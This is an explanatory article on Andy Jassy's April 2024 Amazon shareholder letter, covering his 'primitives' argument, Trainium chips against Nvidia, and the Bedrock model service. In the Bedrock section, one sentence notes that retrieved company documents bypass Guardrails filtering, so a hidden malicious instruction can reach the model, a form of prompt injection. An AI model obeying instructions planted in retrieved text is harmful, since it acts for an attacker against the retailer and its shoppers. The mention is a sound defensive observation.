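# Andy Jassy's April 2024 shareholder letter and Amazon's three layers of generative AI

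## The April 2024 letter and its argument from building blocks

Andy Jassy is the chief executive of Amazon, the American online retailer. Its division Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. On 11 April 2024 Amazon published Jassy's annual letter to its shareholders. In most of it he defends building products by making small, general components, which he calls "primitives", and letting Amazon's own teams and outside customers combine them as they like. Towards the end he applies the idea to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. He divides the field into three layers, with computing for building models at the bottom, existing models offered as a service in the middle and applications at the top, and he presents Amazon as a supplier in all three.

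Jassy joined Amazon in May 1997, according to his April 2026 letter, and headed AWS before becoming chief executive in July 2021. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, began the custom of writing an annual shareholder letter, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy spotlights AI growth, space opportunities* (2024) notes. Amazon reprints his 1997 letter beneath each new one. In it, Bezos promised to explain bold decisions so that shareholders could judge them for themselves. Jassy says he aims to give "more insight into how we're thinking about the company". He is making a case to Amazon's shareholders, and the letter's figures and company history come from Amazon itself.

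The letter's title is confusing because Amazon names each letter after the year it reviews. The April 2024 letter accompanies the annual report for 2023, so it is called the "2023 Letter to Shareholders". Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2023), the regulatory filing for the previous letter, shows the same practice. The "2024 Letter" at the top of Amazon's *Read earlier letters to our shareholders* dates from April 2025 and does not include the three layers.

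### From shop software to storage

The April 2024 letter opens with Amazon's 2023 results. Revenue rose 12% to $575 billion, including $91 billion from AWS, which was up 13%. Jassy then turns to primitives and quotes a 2003 AWS planning document that defines them as "the raw parts or the most foundational-level building blocks for software developers". Primitives do one thing well and are indivisible: "if they can be functionally split into two they must". They are meant to be used together, not as solutions in themselves, and AWS would not add many restrictions to protect developers from their own mistakes.

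Jassy's case for this rule begins with a failure. In its early years Amazon wrote software components for payments, search, ordering and the other work of an online shop, and these helped when it let outside merchants sell on its site. In the early 2000s it agreed to run the website of Target, an American retail chain, on the same components, with Target customising the rest. Amazon therefore had to offer each component separately through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands by which one program calls another. But the company had grown so fast that its engineers had made each component depend on the others, and separating them took far more work than expected.

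The same tangled components also slowed Amazon's own staff. Any new project that needed several teams went through a review called NPI, in which each team estimated how many weeks of labour its share would take. Jassy writes that the bottleneck "frustrated the heck out of us". In response, Amazon rebuilt the components as separate services with stable, documented APIs, so that one team could use another's work without negotiating for it first.

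AWS grew out of this experience. In March 2006 it launched S3, a file storage service, and developers wondered why anyone would sell storage alone. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, followed in August 2006, and a simple database in 2007. Customers could then see how the services fitted together, and companies such as Airbnb and Dropbox built their businesses on them. By April 2024 AWS offered more than 240 such services.

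Jassy extends the argument to warehouses. Amazon had learned to store, pick, pack and ship its own goods, and in 2006 it began selling that service to merchants on its site as Fulfillment by Amazon. It later offered them its cheaper long-term storage, freight service and delivery network. He argues that once a component exists, Amazon can keep it for internal use, sell it separately or combine it with others into a paid product. For example, he wondered whether same-day warehouses could also deliver milk and eggs. Amazon tried this in early 2025, and in April 2026 Jassy reported that sales of perishables through the service had grown more than fortyfold, though from a very low base.

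The Target episode is the most convincing part of Jassy's case for primitives, because he admits a failure and can say exactly what caused it. The successes are harder to credit to primitives alone. In the April 2023 letter he wrote that AWS "had a head start on potential competitors", which would explain a good deal of its growth whatever the design of its products. He also chose his examples with hindsight. In April 2026 he recalled that the original plan for AWS had covered storage, computing, payments and "human intelligence", that some of these did not succeed, and that the first AWS database failed to catch on. In the April 2024 letter he does concede that primitives don't guarantee success, and he advises starting from real customer problems.

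Jassy doesn't discuss the position of outside builders, who depend on whoever owns the block. One of his examples is Buy with Prime, which lets other shops' websites use Amazon's checkout and delivery. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, annotated the following year's letter in Jassy and Quinn (2025), *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's 2024 Letter to Shareholders*. He wrote that other sites are reluctant to hand customer data to a company that is "less a competitor than an apex predator". A shop may therefore refuse to use Buy with Prime even if it thinks the service is excellent.

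### Three ways to get an assistant

Jassy writes that people often ask what Amazon's next big business will be, after its marketplace, its Prime subscription and AWS. He would rather they asked about the next set of primitives, and his answer is generative AI. The public had focused on applications since ChatGPT launched in 2022, and Jassy wanted shareholders to look at the layers beneath them as well.

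For a clothing retailer that wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and returns, the most laborious option is to build the underlying foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can support many applications. Training sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. For both, the retailer would rent machines from AWS, with chips either from Nvidia, the dominant maker, or from Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia lines. It could also pay for SageMaker, AWS software for preparing data and for training and deploying models. The machines, chips and software all belong to the bottom layer.

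Few retailers would go this way. Jassy said on Amazon's earnings call of 3 August 2023 that developing a large language model, a foundation model for text, takes billions of dollars and several years, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon.com, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMZN) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). The spending continues after training, because a company trains a model only from time to time but runs it whenever a customer asks something. Amazon (2018) estimated, before the current generation of models, that companies with machine learning in production spent nine dollars on inference, or running their models, for every dollar on training.

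With the middle layer, the retailer would not have to train a model. It could rent one from Anthropic, Meta or Amazon through Bedrock, a managed AWS service, then supply its returns policy and order records and write only the program that shoppers see. AWS runs and maintains the Bedrock software, while the retailer calls the service and pays for what it uses.

At the top layer, the retailer would buy a finished application. Amazon's closest product in April 2024 was Amazon Q, a workplace assistant that searches a company's documents and answers questions about them. Jassy presented it as a tool for employees, so the retailer's service staff would consult it and pass the answers on to shoppers. If the retailer wanted an assistant that talks to shoppers directly, it might buy one from another software firm. Jassy expected other companies to build "the vast majority" of applications, and he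 hoped they would build them on AWS. In that case, Amazon would still earn money from the retailer's assistant through the firm that sold it.

Jassy assumes, without arguing the point, that AI products can be separated and recombined as storage and computing were. S3 returns the file that a customer stored, so any program can rely on it without regard to how it works inside. A foundation model offers no comparable guarantee. Instructions that work well with one model may work poorly with another, so a company that switches models has to test its whole application again. Jassy comes close to saying so when he writes that customers have found "meaningful iteration" necessary before an application is good enough to release. He treats this as a reason to use Bedrock, where a customer can try several models in one place. It also suggests that these building blocks fit together less easily than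 S3 and EC2 do.

Some of the products fit the 2003 definition badly. A primitive was supposed to do one thing, but by Jassy's own description Amazon Q writes and tests code, converts old Java programs to newer versions, searches company data and summarises what it finds. It is also a solution, which the 2003 document had ruled out. In Jassy's favour, customers can buy the layers separately. They can rent chips without using Bedrock, or use Bedrock without buying an assistant. But between 2003 and 2024 the meaning of "primitive" had loosened from a strict design rule to almost any AWS product.

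### Where the layers came from

Jassy was sorting AI customers into layers well before ChatGPT. BigDATAwire's *AWS Bolsters Machine Learning Services at Re:Invent* (2018) reports that he described three groups at an AWS conference in November 2018: specialists at the bottom of the stack who work directly with programming tools, a middle group who want the guided approach of SageMaker, and others who only want to call a ready-made model. In the 2024 version, SageMaker has moved down to the bottom layer and ready-made models to the middle, which leaves the top for complete applications.

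The April 2023 letter did not include the three layers. Jassy said in it that he could write a whole letter about generative AI but would save that for "a future letter", as GeekWire's *What about Amazon?* reported. The layers appeared in a CNBC interview on 6 July 2023, in which Jassy described "three macro layers", all of them important, according to extracts published by GeekWire. Confino (2023), in *Andy Jassy dismisses Microsoft and Google A.I. 'hype cycle'*, reports that he also contrasted the "hype cycle" around chatbots with a "substance cycle" that Amazon was starting, and that he expected some six to eight foundation models to underlie almost all generative AI tools.

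Four weeks later, on the August earnings call, Jassy gave investors the scheme in nearly its final form. He said that in "these first 2 layers", computing and models, Amazon was "democratizing access to generative AI". Axios' *Amazon CEO* (2023) had already quoted the verb in a headline that April. His reasons were that AWS was lowering the cost of training and running models, offering a choice of models where there had been one option, and making it simpler for companies of any size to adapt a model to their own data. He then discussed applications separately. The April 2024 letter instead describes the AWS services "at all three layers of the stack" as primitives that democratize AI.

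Jassy never explained the extension, and he may simply have been tidying up a spoken remark. Still, the reasons he gave in August do not easily apply to the top layer. Cheaper computing and a wider choice of models help other companies build products, but a finished assistant from Amazon competes with those products. On the August call, the only top-layer product Jassy named was CodeWhisperer, which suggests code to programmers. By April 2024, AWS had Amazon Q to sell at that layer.

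Jassy dropped the three layers from his April 2025 letter, which he arranged around questions that begin with "why". He still wrote of "key primitives (or building blocks)" for AI, including chips, SageMaker, Bedrock and tools for creating agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He predicted that inference would become another building-block service alongside computing and storage. Del Rey (2025), in *Andy Jassy's shareholder letter highlights his quest to resurrect the startup*, took the letter's theme to be a return to the start-up that Amazon once was.

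The April 2026 letter no longer used the word "primitives" either. Jassy listed much the same kinds of product as reasons to choose AWS, but he gave far more space to Amazon's chip business and to a planned $200 billion of capital spending that year. Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* (2026) leads its summary with these points. He hardly mentioned marketplace sellers, who had supplied his main example outside computing two years earlier. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas called their absence "striking" in Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's annual letter to shareholders didn't say* (2026).

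### How analysts and reporters read it

The sharpest reading of the three layers came before the letter, in Constellation Research's *AWS closes generative AI narrative gap, plays on choice, Trainium, Inferentia chips*, published after the August 2023 call. It described AWS as caught between Microsoft and Google, which both had AI assistants to show off. By dividing the field into layers, Jassy could tell investors that the race was much wider than assistants and that AWS was strong in the rest of it. The firm approved, and found a pitch without a long list of assistants "almost refreshing". Its reading fits the timing, since Jassy presented the layers in the same interview in which he dismissed the chatbot hype. The layers may be convenient for Amazon and still be accurate, since customers do buy computing, models and applications separately.

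When the letter came out, Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's shareholder letter talks AWS' approach to generative AI* interpreted primitives as Amazon's way of bringing more of its customers' computing work to AWS. It highlighted the company's "spin on the application layer", the passage in which Jassy leaves others to build most applications and hopes AWS will host them.

GeekWire, a technology news site in Amazon's home city of Seattle, was less impressed. Its reporter found that on AI Jassy mostly repeated products and a three-layer strategy that the company had already announced. That is fair, because the passage closely follows the August call. Jassy did add the connection to primitives, which presented the products as the latest stage in AWS's history.

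GeekWire also noticed that Jassy's letter did not directly mention regulation or the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust suit against Amazon. He did discuss regulators on CNBC the same day, though. He told the "sad story" of Amazon's attempt to buy the robot maker iRobot, which it had dropped after American and European regulators opposed the deal, and said that much of their scrutiny of acquisitions was "outside the bounds of the law".

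Axios' *Amazon CEO* focused on the letter's financial implications. Companies have to spend enormous sums on data centres, chips and staff before AI products earn large returns, and Wall Street was watching how big technology firms managed those costs. Axios expected savings in Amazon's delivery network to matter more as AWS moved into more expensive work. Jassy's own answer on costs was in the bottom layer, where Amazon was designing chips to compete with Nvidia's.

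## The bottom layer: Trainium, Inferentia and the dependence on Nvidia

Jassy writes that developers had trained "virtually all the leading FMs" (foundation models) on Nvidia chips, and that AWS rented out the widest range of machines containing them. But he says the chips were scarce, and their cost remained a problem for customers whose models were growing. Customers had therefore asked AWS for AI chips with better price-performance, or more computing per dollar. In response, Amazon had designed Trainium to train models and Inferentia to run them. Jassy describes the second generation of each as "meaningfully more price-performant" than the first and than "other alternatives". He names Anthropic, Airbnb, Hugging Face, Qualtrics, Ricoh and Snap as users.

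The claim about Nvidia was nearly right, and the word "virtually" left room for exceptions. The large exception was Google, which reported in December 2023 that it had trained its Gemini models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). This mattered to Amazon because it showed that a cloud company could build a leading model on chips of its own design, and that a direct rival had done so first.

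Jassy's claim about price-performance is harder to check because he gives no figure for the AI chips and names no competitor. For Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, he cites an advantage of about 40% over leading rivals. Trainium2 was also not yet available, since he writes elsewhere in the letter that it "will deliver" training up to four times faster than the first Trainium.

SageMaker, the model-building software in this layer, also tracks customers' experiments and spreads training over many machines. Jassy reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, trains models 40% faster with it, and that Workday, a business software firm, used it to cut its models' response delay by 80%. He doesn't say what either company used before, so part of the gains may come from a poor starting point.

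### Why a slower chip can be the better buy

Amazon can compete with Nvidia without making chips as fast. A chip half as fast as another is still the better buy if it costs less than half as much to own, counting electricity, cooling and networking as well as the purchase price. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Trainium2 on this basis with Nvidia's GB200, which was not yet on the market when Jassy wrote.

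| | Nvidia GB200 | Trainium2 | Trainium2 breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion operations a second, or TFLOP/s) | 2,500 | 667 | 27% of the GB200's cost |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes read a second) | 8,000 | 2,900 | 36% of the GB200's cost |

The last column is Trainium2's speed divided by the GB200's. Suppose hypothetically that the GB200 costs $10 an hour and Trainium2 costs $3. Each dollar per hour then buys 250 TFLOP/s from Nvidia and 222 from Amazon, so Nvidia's chip is the better buy for work limited by arithmetic speed. Amazon's is the better buy for work limited by memory bandwidth, because the same dollar buys 967 gigabytes a second, about a fifth more than Nvidia's 800.

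SemiAnalysis's own cost estimates showed the same split, with Nvidia well ahead on the cost of training arithmetic and Trainium2 highly competitive on the cost of memory bandwidth and of generating text. The firm warned that chips never reach the arithmetic speeds on their specification sheets. It also compared whole systems, because large models run on many linked chips. Nvidia's system of 72 GB200s had 3.1 times the memory bandwidth of Amazon's, so Amazon's would have to cost about 32% as much to match it on bandwidth per dollar.

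The two stages of answering a prompt explain why memory matters so much. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, calls them "prefill" and "decode". In prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt and handles many tokens (short pieces of text) together. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip has to read the parameters again, along with a stored record of the conversation, and it does little arithmetic on what it reads.

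If a model's parameters take up 50 gigabytes, Trainium2 can read them 58 times a second, so it can't generate more than 58 tokens a second in a single conversation, however fast its arithmetic is. The GB200's limit would be 160. Providers get more total output from a chip by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but the chip still has to read each user's conversation separately.

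Some kinds of training also rely heavily on memory. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic was expanding this kind of training more aggressively than any other AI lab, and that this was why it would bet on a chip that trailed Nvidia's on every specification.

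### Why customers stayed with Nvidia

In May 2024, six weeks after the letter, Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* gave a much less flattering picture of demand for Amazon's chips. It drew on confidential Amazon documents, including an assessment that staff had prepared in April. Among AWS's largest customers in 2023, use of Trainium was 0.5% of the use of Nvidia's chips, and use of Inferentia was 2.7%.

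The documents also show that some customers had told Amazon that Inferentia was behind Nvidia's chips in both performance and cost efficiency, the opposite of what Jassy told shareholders, though the article doesn't specify the generation of Inferentia. AWS was short of Nvidia chips, and some of its largest customers still refused Amazon's as a substitute, which delayed services and put millions of dollars of revenue at risk. Amazon's own retail team had used Nvidia chips to build an image-generation model.

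The main obstacle was software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of tools, code libraries and programming languages that Nvidia launched in 2006. Years of AI research code were written for it. The equivalent for Amazon's chips is Neuron, and one document contains an admission that Neuron in its current state "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA". Meta, Netflix and others wouldn't consider Trainium for training until Neuron supported fully sharded data parallel, a standard way of dividing a model's training among many chips.

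Snowflake, a data company and a large AWS customer, trained its Arctic language model on Nvidia chips rented from AWS because it had designed the model around CUDA. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told Business Insider that changing chips risked unexpected results. A failed training run is expensive, so a cheaper chip has to save a great deal to justify the risk. AWS still earned money from the rental, though probably less than it would have made on its own chips.

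Amazon's Graviton chips had earlier taken over work from Intel's processors, but Amazon was in a much stronger position then because AWS had set the standards for cloud computing. In AI, where Nvidia had set the standards, Amazon was asking customers to leave a system they already knew.

Amazon replied that its AI chips were still fairly new, and that it judged them by total use and customer feedback, both "growing well", rather than by their share of the work. It added that AWS had spent a decade building up Nvidia capacity, so heavy use of it was to be expected, and that matching CUDA was not necessarily Neuron's goal. These are reasonable points about a young product, and the percentages are for 2023, before customers had Trainium2. But Amazon did not dispute the percentages, and they make Jassy's list of customers look less impressive, because he doesn't indicate how much each company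 used the chips. Anthropic, the most important customer on the list, had agreed to use them as part of a deal in which Amazon invested about $4 billion in the company.

### Anthropic's part in Trainium

In December 2024 AWS and Anthropic announced Project Rainier, a group of linked data centres containing hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. By autumn 2025 it had 500,000, and Amazon planned to reach a million by the end of that year, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*. Jassy said Anthropic was training its latest Claude models on Rainier. He also said customers had booked all the available Trainium2 capacity, but acknowledged that a few large customers were using most of it.

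Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Anthropic was also heavily involved in Trainium's design, and described the chip as "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". They expected Anthropic to use far more Trainium2 chips than Amazon's own services did. A large and demanding customer is valuable to a chip designer, but Anthropic employs specialists who can write software for an unfamiliar chip, which most of the companies in the Business Insider documents were unwilling to do. Its use of Trainium was therefore weak evidence that an ordinary AWS customer could switch.

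Anthropic didn't rely on Trainium alone. SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that Google was handling most of Anthropic's inference. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, has since said Google's TPUs did almost all of Anthropic's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. His remark appears in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙's Chinese account of a podcast. It is hard to reconcile with Jassy's statement about Rainier unless Trainium mainly did the later stages, such as reinforcement learning. That would fit the chip's strength in memory, but neither Patel nor Jassy said how the work was divided. OpenAI, whose models had run largely on Nvidia chips, later committed to using Trainium as well.

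Jassy finally put a number on price-performance on the autumn 2025 earnings call, when he said that Trainium2's was 30% to 40% better than that of "other options out there". He again named no rival chip or task. The SemiAnalysis figures suggest that, to beat the GB200 by that margin, Trainium2 would have to cost 26% to 28% as much for work limited by memory and 19% to 21% as much for work limited by arithmetic. The first is easier to believe than the second. Jassy may also have had older Nvidia chips in mind, which would be easier to beat.

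The Next Platform noticed that Amazon now used Trainium for inference as well as training, and inferred that the company was sidelining Inferentia. It estimated that about 65% of Amazon's spending on AI hardware that quarter still went on systems built around graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia makes.

### Better software and an outside test

Amazon addressed the software problem in October 2026 with TorchNeuron, which connects its chips to PyTorch. PyTorch is the programming library that 85% of AI researchers use, according to *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026). In Amazon's demonstration, engineers ran the same training program on a conventional chip and on Trainium, changing only the setting that selects the chip, and the model learned at the same rate on both.

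*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains why this mattered. Under the older software, PyTorch collected instructions into a batch and converted them for the chip instead of carrying out each one as it arrived, so researchers had to insert special commands throughout their code. They also had to use separate tools to divide work among chips instead of PyTorch's normal ones, which include the kind of sharding that Meta and Netflix had asked for. TorchNeuron supports the normal way of working. SemiAnalysis's engineers used it for a couple of weeks and liked it, although they ran into bugs and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

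A month later SemiAnalysis published *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), a test of Trainium3, the next generation. Chen, Shan and Gao replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on different chips and measured the work done per dollar. At every response speed they tested, Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other chip except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. This supports Amazon's price-performance claim much better than anything in the April 2024 letter.

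Most of Trainium3's advantage came from its lower cost. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives $1.05 an hour for each Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200. At equal speed, Trainium3 would deliver 2.2 times the performance per dollar. Its best result was 2.28 times, so it was only about 4% faster. Trainium3 was slower to begin answering, producing its first token within 4.5 seconds nine times out of ten, compared with 1.8 seconds for the GB300 system.

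The hourly costs are estimates of the cost of owning and running the chips. AWS customers pay Amazon's rental price, which includes a profit, so they benefit from the cost advantage only as far as Amazon passes it on. Amazon's engineers helped SemiAnalysis validate some of its technical measurements, but the firm still put Vera Rubin ahead of Trainium3.

AWS began renting out Vera Rubin machines on 1 December 2026, days after the test appeared. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said they were two and a half times as good at inference as the GB300 generation (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). He also said AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more over two years. Amazon has become a serious competitor to Nvidia but is still one of its biggest customers.

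### From renting chips to selling them

At the same event AWS announced Trainium3SR, which runs the two stages of inference on different chips. Trainium3 does the prefill, and a new chip with very fast on-chip memory does the decode, so data has less distance to travel. Dotson reports that Ergo, a new Amazon model, generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on both chips together. AWS is offering it only as a limited preview. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, with five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3.

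Amazon also intends to supply Trainium to customers outside AWS at the end of 2027. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that customers kept asking for this, according to a Chinese report of the call by 鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, trace the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025 that moved Annapurna Labs, the chip designer Amazon bought in 2015, out of AWS and into a group that reports directly to Jassy. They think Amazon has a strong case because other chip makers charge large markups. Google is already ahead of Amazon here. Its outside TPU customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*.

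Amazon doesn't publish Trainium's revenue. It has given a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) for its whole chip business, which was more than $20 billion in April 2026 and more than $25 billion in July. Amazon (2026) reports a run rate of $184 billion for all of AWS in the third quarter. The chip figures include Graviton, a processor for ordinary computing that was established long before the AI boom. Jassy also combined Trainium and Graviton when he said in October that revenue commitments had grown more than twentyfold in a year. The AI chips have clearly grown a great deal since 2023, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the chip revenue they bring in.

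### Is a rented chip a primitive?

A rented Trainium machine meets much of the 2003 definition of a primitive. It does one job, the arithmetic of AI models, and the customer decides what to build with it. SageMaker fits the definition much less well, because Jassy describes it as "end-to-end" and says it does at least four jobs.

Amazon has not consistently followed the rule that a primitive must be split if it can be. It began with separate chips for training and inference, then used Trainium for both. With Trainium3SR it has split inference between two chips, in keeping with the rule, but it presents them to customers as one system.

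The 2003 document also promised "maximum developer flexibility", and by that standard Nvidia's chips were the better primitive in April 2024. A company could write software for them once and run it on AWS, Microsoft's cloud or Google's, while software written for Trainium ran only on machines rented from Amazon. TorchNeuron has since made it easier to move existing code to Trainium, and if the outside sales go ahead, customers will no longer need AWS to use the chip.

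## The middle layer: Bedrock and models sold as a service

Jassy's middle layer is for the majority of companies, which want a model that already works rather than an AI chip to rent and write software for. By April 2024, Bedrock offered models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Stability AI, Cohere and Amazon itself. Jassy writes in the letter that Bedrock had "tens of thousands of active customers after just a few months". He also writes that Bedrock "invented this layer", that Anthropic's Claude 3 was the best-performing language model in the world, and that customers "don't want only one model".

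### How Bedrock answers a question

Suppose a shopper asks the clothing retailer's assistant whether she can return a coat she bought in a sale five weeks ago. The retailer's program sends her question to Bedrock with written instructions and the name of the model to use.

Bedrock first checks the question against Guardrails, filters that the retailer has configured. The retailer might have listed topics to refuse, such as legal advice, and chosen how strictly to block insults or violent content. If the question fails, Bedrock returns a stock refusal without sending the question to the model.

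Knowledge Bases then searches the retailer's returns policy. The model wasn't trained on this policy, so without the search its answer would be a guess. When the retailer set up the service, Bedrock split the policy into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It now converts the shopper's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

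The model writes an answer from those passages, and Guardrails screens it before the shopper reads it. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may find last year's policy or the model may misread the current one. Guardrails also doesn't screen the retrieved passages, so a malicious instruction hidden in a company document can reach the model.

The retailer pays for each token of text going in and coming out. Ergo, Amazon's newest model, costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). If the instructions, question and retrieved passages total 2,000 tokens and the answer is 200, the model costs the retailer 0.26 cents. Input accounts for more than three quarters of that, so a retailer that wants to save money should look first at how many passages it retrieves.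 AWS charges separately for the filtering and the search.

Bedrock's Agents feature lets the assistant act as well as answer. The retailer describes operations its systems can perform, such as looking up an order or issuing a return label. The model chooses one, Bedrock runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Errors become more serious because the model may refund the wrong order.

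Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The retailer supplies examples of good replies, and Bedrock trains a private copy of the model to imitate them. This works well for tone and format, but retrieval is better for facts that change, because the retailer only has to replace a document.

### Did Bedrock invent the layer?

Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, debuted in November 2021. It made the service generally available in January 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available* (2023). Amazon announced Bedrock on 13 April 2023 as a limited preview, AWSInsider (2023) reported. At the time, *AWS Joins the Generative AI Race* described Amazon as joining Google, Meta and Microsoft in offering generated text and images. Google made generative models generally available on Vertex AI, its machine-learning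 service, that June, and Amazon made Bedrock generally available in late September.

Jassy defines the middle layer as a managed service in which customers take an existing model, adapt it with their own data and use a cloud provider's security. Azure OpenAI Service fitted that description before Bedrock existed, so his claim that Bedrock invented this layer is wrong.

Amazon deserves credit for offering models from competing companies in one service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (2023) lists models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI and Amazon. Microsoft had built its service around a single supplier and added others later. Jassy's claim would have been much easier to defend if he had said only that Bedrock made a choice of suppliers its main selling point.

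### Claude 3's weeks at the top

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. The best-known public ranking at the time was Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led it for most of a year. In late March the largest Claude 3 model, Opus, passed GPT-4 by two points, close to a tie. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April and regained first place the same week Jassy's letter came out.

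His claim was therefore reasonable when he wrote it but out of date almost as soon as shareholders could read it. He also didn't mention in the letter that Amazon had completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic two weeks earlier. But the quick reversal supports his next argument, because a company that had committed to the best model in March would have had a reason to want a different one by mid-April.

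### One model or several

Jassy argues that customers need different models, and different sizes of model, for different applications. A large model may be worth its price for a difficult legal question but a waste of money for sorting emails. The previous November, Amazon (2023) said that AI was changing so fast that the ability to adapt was perhaps a customer's most valuable tool, and that Bedrock made moving between models "as easy as an API call". That was an exaggeration, because each maker's models had their own request format. AWS introduced a common format in May 2024, after the letter.

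Using one supplier also makes sense, because the company has to negotiate, test and check security only once, and its staff learn how the models behave. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. In another 2025 survey, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% of large companies were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. These results are compatible because companies add models more readily than they drop a supplier, and several of their models may come from the same maker.

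Evidence from 2026 points more strongly towards variety, mainly because of cost. In a Capgemini survey that Millward cites, 59% of senior executives said AI spending had significantly exceeded their expectations or budgets. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also became more popular. Their share of the tokens passing through a gateway run by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Customers who use such a gateway are probably keener than most to mix models, but the rise is still large.

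According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy said on Amazon's October 2026 earnings call that over the next two to three years, six to eight models could become capable of handling at least 95% of work. He had used the same range in July 2023. To show that early leaders don't last, he recalled that people had once expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate AI programming, and that PyTorch was now much bigger. The example supports only half of his argument, because one dominant tool replaced another, which is what someone who expects a single winning model would predict.

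Amazon is now building products for both possibilities. In December 2026 it previewed a routing feature that sends difficult requests to expensive models and simple ones to cheaper ones. It also offers Bedrock Managed Agents, which Amazon (2026) describes as optimised for OpenAI's models and built with OpenAI's software for running agents. Customers who choose Managed Agents will find it harder to switch to Claude. AgentCore, another part of Bedrock, works with any model.

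### OpenAI arrives, and Bedrock grows

Jassy wrote in April 2024 that Bedrock had the broadest selection of models, but it had none from OpenAI. A customer who wanted GPT-4 had to go to OpenAI or Microsoft. AWS added two open-weight OpenAI models in August 2025, but OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft kept the leading ones off Bedrock. Amazon added those in preview on 28 April 2026, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced revised terms, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

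InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the general release followed in June at the same prices OpenAI charges directly. Customers still had a reason to buy through AWS, because many have promised to spend a certain amount with it and OpenAI's models count towards the total. They can also keep their existing access controls and activity logs. By October Amazon had added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Google's Gemini was not among the additions it announced.

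Amazon's results show that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. These figures can't be used to calculate how much prices fell, because the first covers all customers and the second only the largest American companies. Token counts also overstate the growth of the business, since agents can use huge numbers of tokens on a single task. Even so, the rise in spending strongly suggests that large companies are doing more than experimenting with Bedrock.

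Jassy predicted on the October call that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's virtual-machine service. Amazon doesn't publish revenue for either, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether he was right. Bedrock could match EC2's sales and still earn Amazon less, because Amazon owns the machines it rents out, but when a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, it keeps a fee and much of the money goes to Anthropic. Anthropic does, however, spend a good deal of its income on Amazon's computers.

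### Amazon's own models

Amazon could keep more of that money by selling its own models. It announced the first, Titan, alongside Bedrock (AWS, 2023), and replaced it in December 2024 with Nova, a cheaper and more capable family. Neither displaced the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip work, said in December 2026 that the company had paused model releases to rebuild its technology and development process, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

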